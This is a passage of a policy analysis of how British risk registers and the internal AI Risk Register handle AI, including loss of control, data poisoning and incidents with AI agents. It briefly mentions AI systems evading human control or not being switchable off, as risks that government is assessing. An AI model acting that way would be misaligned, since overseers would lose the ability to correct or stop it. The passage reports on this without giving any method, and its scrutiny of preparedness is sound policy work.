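HM Government also included a workshop exercise for organisations that want to use the analysis. Participants choose several chronic risks, write a short scenario in which the risks combine, and trace the consequences up to 20 years ahead. In the worked example, criminals use AI to design ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), firms try to hire more people to defend themselves, and a skills shortage leaves many of them exposed. Officials warn participants against "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives", but suggest starting with a session in which nobody rejects an idea as too improbable.

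CLTR had asked for an assessment that looked 15 to 25 years ahead. The exercise looks roughly that far ahead but leaves the assessment to its participants. In their own pages on AI, officials distinguish "short-term trajectories" from "longer-term uncertainties" but don't give dates for either.

Under this method, nobody has to invent a probability for an unprecedented AI event, which is a clear advantage. But readers cannot tell whether officials consider AI a bigger problem than plant pests, which are also on the list, and it will be hard to check later whether the assessors were right.

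### What the analysis covers on AI

Officials say their assessment focuses on frontier AI, although many of the risks also apply to other systems. They begin with three lasting challenges: misuse, disruption to society and the economy, and advances that outpace safety measures.

Much of what follows is not specific to frontier AI. Officials discuss biased decisions, privacy, copyright, fraud, child sexual abuse material and "data poisoning", in which an attacker adds harmful material to the data used to train a model. They also mention that tax revenue could fall if fewer people have jobs. They give three examples of vulnerabilities: bias against disadvantaged groups, the automation of repetitive work in fields such as finance and insurance, and cyber attacks by people who previously lacked the skills.

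The example mitigations are the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models; an AI laboratory in the National Health Service; and the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced in 2024 to improve cyber resilience. These only partly match the vulnerabilities, since none of them would do much for workers, such as insurance clerks, whose jobs had been automated.

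The most useful page for an emergency planner is a diagram that links AI to seven other risks. Five are chronic: organised crime, fraud, disinformation, harm to vulnerable people and the dominance of large technology companies. The other two, cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks, are acute. Officials wrote that AI could help people carry out more sophisticated cyber attacks, and that frontier AI "may be used to design bioweapons".

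This is an improvement on 2023, when officials said that AI had implications for acute risks but did not name an emergency it would make worse. But the link to bioweapons is only a single line in the diagram, and the main text on AI does not discuss it. A planner therefore can't tell how strong officials think the link is or whether it changes the likelihood of an attack.

Three of the five subjects missing from the 2023 register are also missing here: loss of control, accidents caused by AI in critical systems, and catastrophe. The closest the AI pages come to mentioning loss of control is the phrase "outpacing safety measures", which could refer to anything from a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to a system that nobody can switch off.

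Officials knew about the subject. They cited GO-Science's 2023 annex on frontier AI, but only to support a sentence about AI passing exams and making pictures. Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser, who wrote one of the forewords, had told the Lords inquiry that nobody had set out warning signs for catastrophic AI risks. The AI pages do not set out any either.

If loss of control is left out of a document about chronic risks because it would be a sudden event, it belongs in the National Risk Register. But the government leaves AI out of the register's scored entries because it classes AI as chronic.

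The analysis may also become outdated quickly. Pat McFadden, the minister who introduced it, promised a new version before the end of the Parliament, which could last until 2029. Officials wrote that the computing power used to train AI models was doubling every three to four months, an eightfold to 16-fold increase each year.

### The AI Risk Register

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) kept the other promise much faster, setting up the Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023, within months of the register's publication. The team brings together policymakers and AI experts, and one of its main jobs is to maintain the AI Risk Register.

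Few people outside government seem to have known that this document existed. In December 2024 a peer asked in a written question whether ministers would introduce the AI risk register that the previous government had announced that February. Vallance (2024) replied for the government, in *Artificial Intelligence*, that officials had introduced it in 2023 and that it identified individual risks to national security, the economy and society. He added that the government was "considering how best to engage the wider public on our understanding of AI risks". He did not promise to publish the register, and two years later no public version seems to have appeared.

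In February 2026, another written question was whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered for the Cabinet Office without saying yes or no. He said the government kept the register's risks under review, and that AI was already in the 2025 edition as a chronic risk and in the Chronic Risks Analysis. He added that DSIT's AI Risk Register "includes AI-loss-of control scenarios".

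This is the best public evidence that the British government has worked on loss of control as a risk to the country, and not only as a research topic. It also weakens one explanation for the gap in the National Risk Register, that such a scenario would be too speculative to write, because officials have written at least two. Those scenarios may be unsuitable for emergency planning, since one that helps a policy team think about regulation may not help a hospital decide what to prepare for.

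Nobody outside government can judge what came of the separate assessments. Ministers have not said whether the scenarios have likelihood or impact scores, how severe they are, or whether outside experts have challenged them. There may be good reasons to keep some details secret, especially on weapons and cyber attacks, but the government publishes a version of the NSRA, which is also classified.

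A third question, tabled on the same day as the one to Jarvis, asked how the government coordinated its preparedness for loss of control across departments. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied in March that many experts took the possibility seriously. He described two research efforts, AISI's work on capabilities that could help AI evade human control and the Alignment Project, a fund of up to £27 million for research into AI systems that reliably follow people's goals. He did not name a committee, plan or lead department for an emergency, which is what the question had asked about. In a separate answer that day, he said the government was preparing for emerging AI risks, including "the possibility of very rapid progress".

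### AI in the 2025 register

The government has published two more editions of the National Risk Register since 2023. The first, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), repeats the two sentences on AI from page 17 of the 2023 edition word for word. A table of the 26 chronic risks, with a line for "impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence", replaced the 200-word box on AI and the boxes on the other chronic risks. The section on chronic risks therefore had less about AI than in 2023. Officials could reasonably have left the detail to the Chronic Risks Analysis, but they did not publish that for another six months.

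The UK Government described this edition, published on 16 January 2025, as the first to draw on a "dynamic" NSRA, in which officials reassess risks more often instead of all at once. The government's list of 11 key changes since 2023 includes new scenarios for cyber attacks on health care and transport but does not mention AI.

### AI in the 2026 register

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) followed on 14 July 2026. Darren Jones, who had complained in 2023 that AI was "barely mentioned", presented it to Parliament as chief secretary to the prime minister. In the Cabinet Office's press release for the launch, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), Jones said that AI gave criminals new ways to attack computer systems but also brought huge opportunities.

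The Cabinet Office counted seven new risks and named five of them. An accompanying booklet, the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), describes three more. That makes eight, so the official count may treat two of them as one.

| New risk | Background that officials gave |
|---|---|
| Interference in democratic processes | Threats to democracy |
| Cyber attack on data infrastructure | Reliance on vulnerable technology; spread of AI |
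| Cyber attack on water infrastructure | Reported attacks on the water sector; spread of AI |
| Cyber attack on police systems | Spread of AI |
| Digital resilience failure | The global IT outage of July 2024 |
| Disruption of data infrastructure | Reliance on vulnerable technology |
| Disruption of the criminal justice system | Possible sudden strain on essential services |
| Accidental damage to the gas transmission network | Possible sudden strain on essential services |

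The totals fit the figure of seven added risks. The 2025 edition had 89 risks. Officials removed one, the disruption of Russian gas supplies, and the 2026 edition has 95 (87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios).

AI had a smaller part in the three cyber additions than the launch may have suggested. The Cabinet Office wrote that it had added them "amid a rapid increase in the sophistication and proliferation of artificial intelligence", but did not say that the increase caused the additions. According to the guide, AI can automate the launching of attacks, which makes them faster and more efficient and allows less skilled people to attempt them. But that applies to cyber attacks in general, and for the water entry, officials cited real attacks on the sector.

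Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* (2026) reported that all three have a likelihood of 5–25% and a "moderate" impact. In the water scenario, an attacker's malware causes a company to lose control of its systems, and recovery could take several months. This is not loss of control in the AI sense, because a person is behind the attack.

Digital resilience failure is closer to an AI accident, although officials based it on an ordinary IT outage. Infosecurity Magazine listed effects on communications, emergency services, transport, border control and finance. The guide's matrix rates the risk 4 for both likelihood and impact, one level higher on impact than the three cyber attacks. Preparing for it would also prepare planners for some of the consequences of a serious AI failure, whatever the cause.

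Neither AI nor loss of control has its own entry among the additions. In the guide, the UK Government still gives "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as an example of a chronic risk. On the same day, the Cabinet Office placed AI under "longer term challenges" in its progress report on resilience, where it discussed jobs, deepfakes and public trust.

The most important change for AI is that, whenever officials update the NSRA or the register, the owner of each risk must now provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, appear in acute events and make them worse. Stephen Cave recommended something similar to the Lords committee in 2021, when he argued for considering AI throughout the assessment. The requirement also partly addresses CLTR's complaint that AI was missing from the acute risks.

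The rule's effect will depend on what the owners write and how much of it the government publishes. The rule is also limited to emergencies already on the list. The owner of the water entry can explain how AI makes an attack on a water company more likely, but no owner has to write about an emergency that begins with an AI system acting outside human oversight, because the list has no entry for it.

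### Preparing for incidents with AI agents

On 12 October 2026, the government announced a set of measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber security, were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which can carry out complex tasks with little supervision. Officials warned that a major incident involving these agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are set up to handle, and that responding would take new expertise and capabilities.

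The government also said it would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider rules to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, explicitly including loss of control. It would look at how to identify and report near misses, which could eventually give assessors some of the data they need to estimate how likely an accident is.

Most of this was at an early stage. The government was already using AI to find weaknesses in its own systems, and two pilots had helped to identify and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. But it had said only that it would "explore" or "look at" measures on agents, loss of control and near misses, and officials still had to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators of essential services.

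In November the head of the NCSC warned that Britain faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations with old weaknesses that AI can find and exploit. The register's assessors also estimate the likelihood of malicious risks over two years, so the timing of these attacks is no reason to leave them out. The existing cyber entries may cover many of them, although an AI-powered attack can be far less severe than a reasonable worst case.

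None of the measures announced in October changes AI's place in the register. The July edition still treats AI as a chronic risk, although the government's definition of an acute risk covers a fast-moving incident that needs new response capabilities. Officials can now add a scenario to the classified assessment whenever they have the evidence. The public may have to wait longer to see it, because the last two editions of the register each came out about a year and a half after the previous one.
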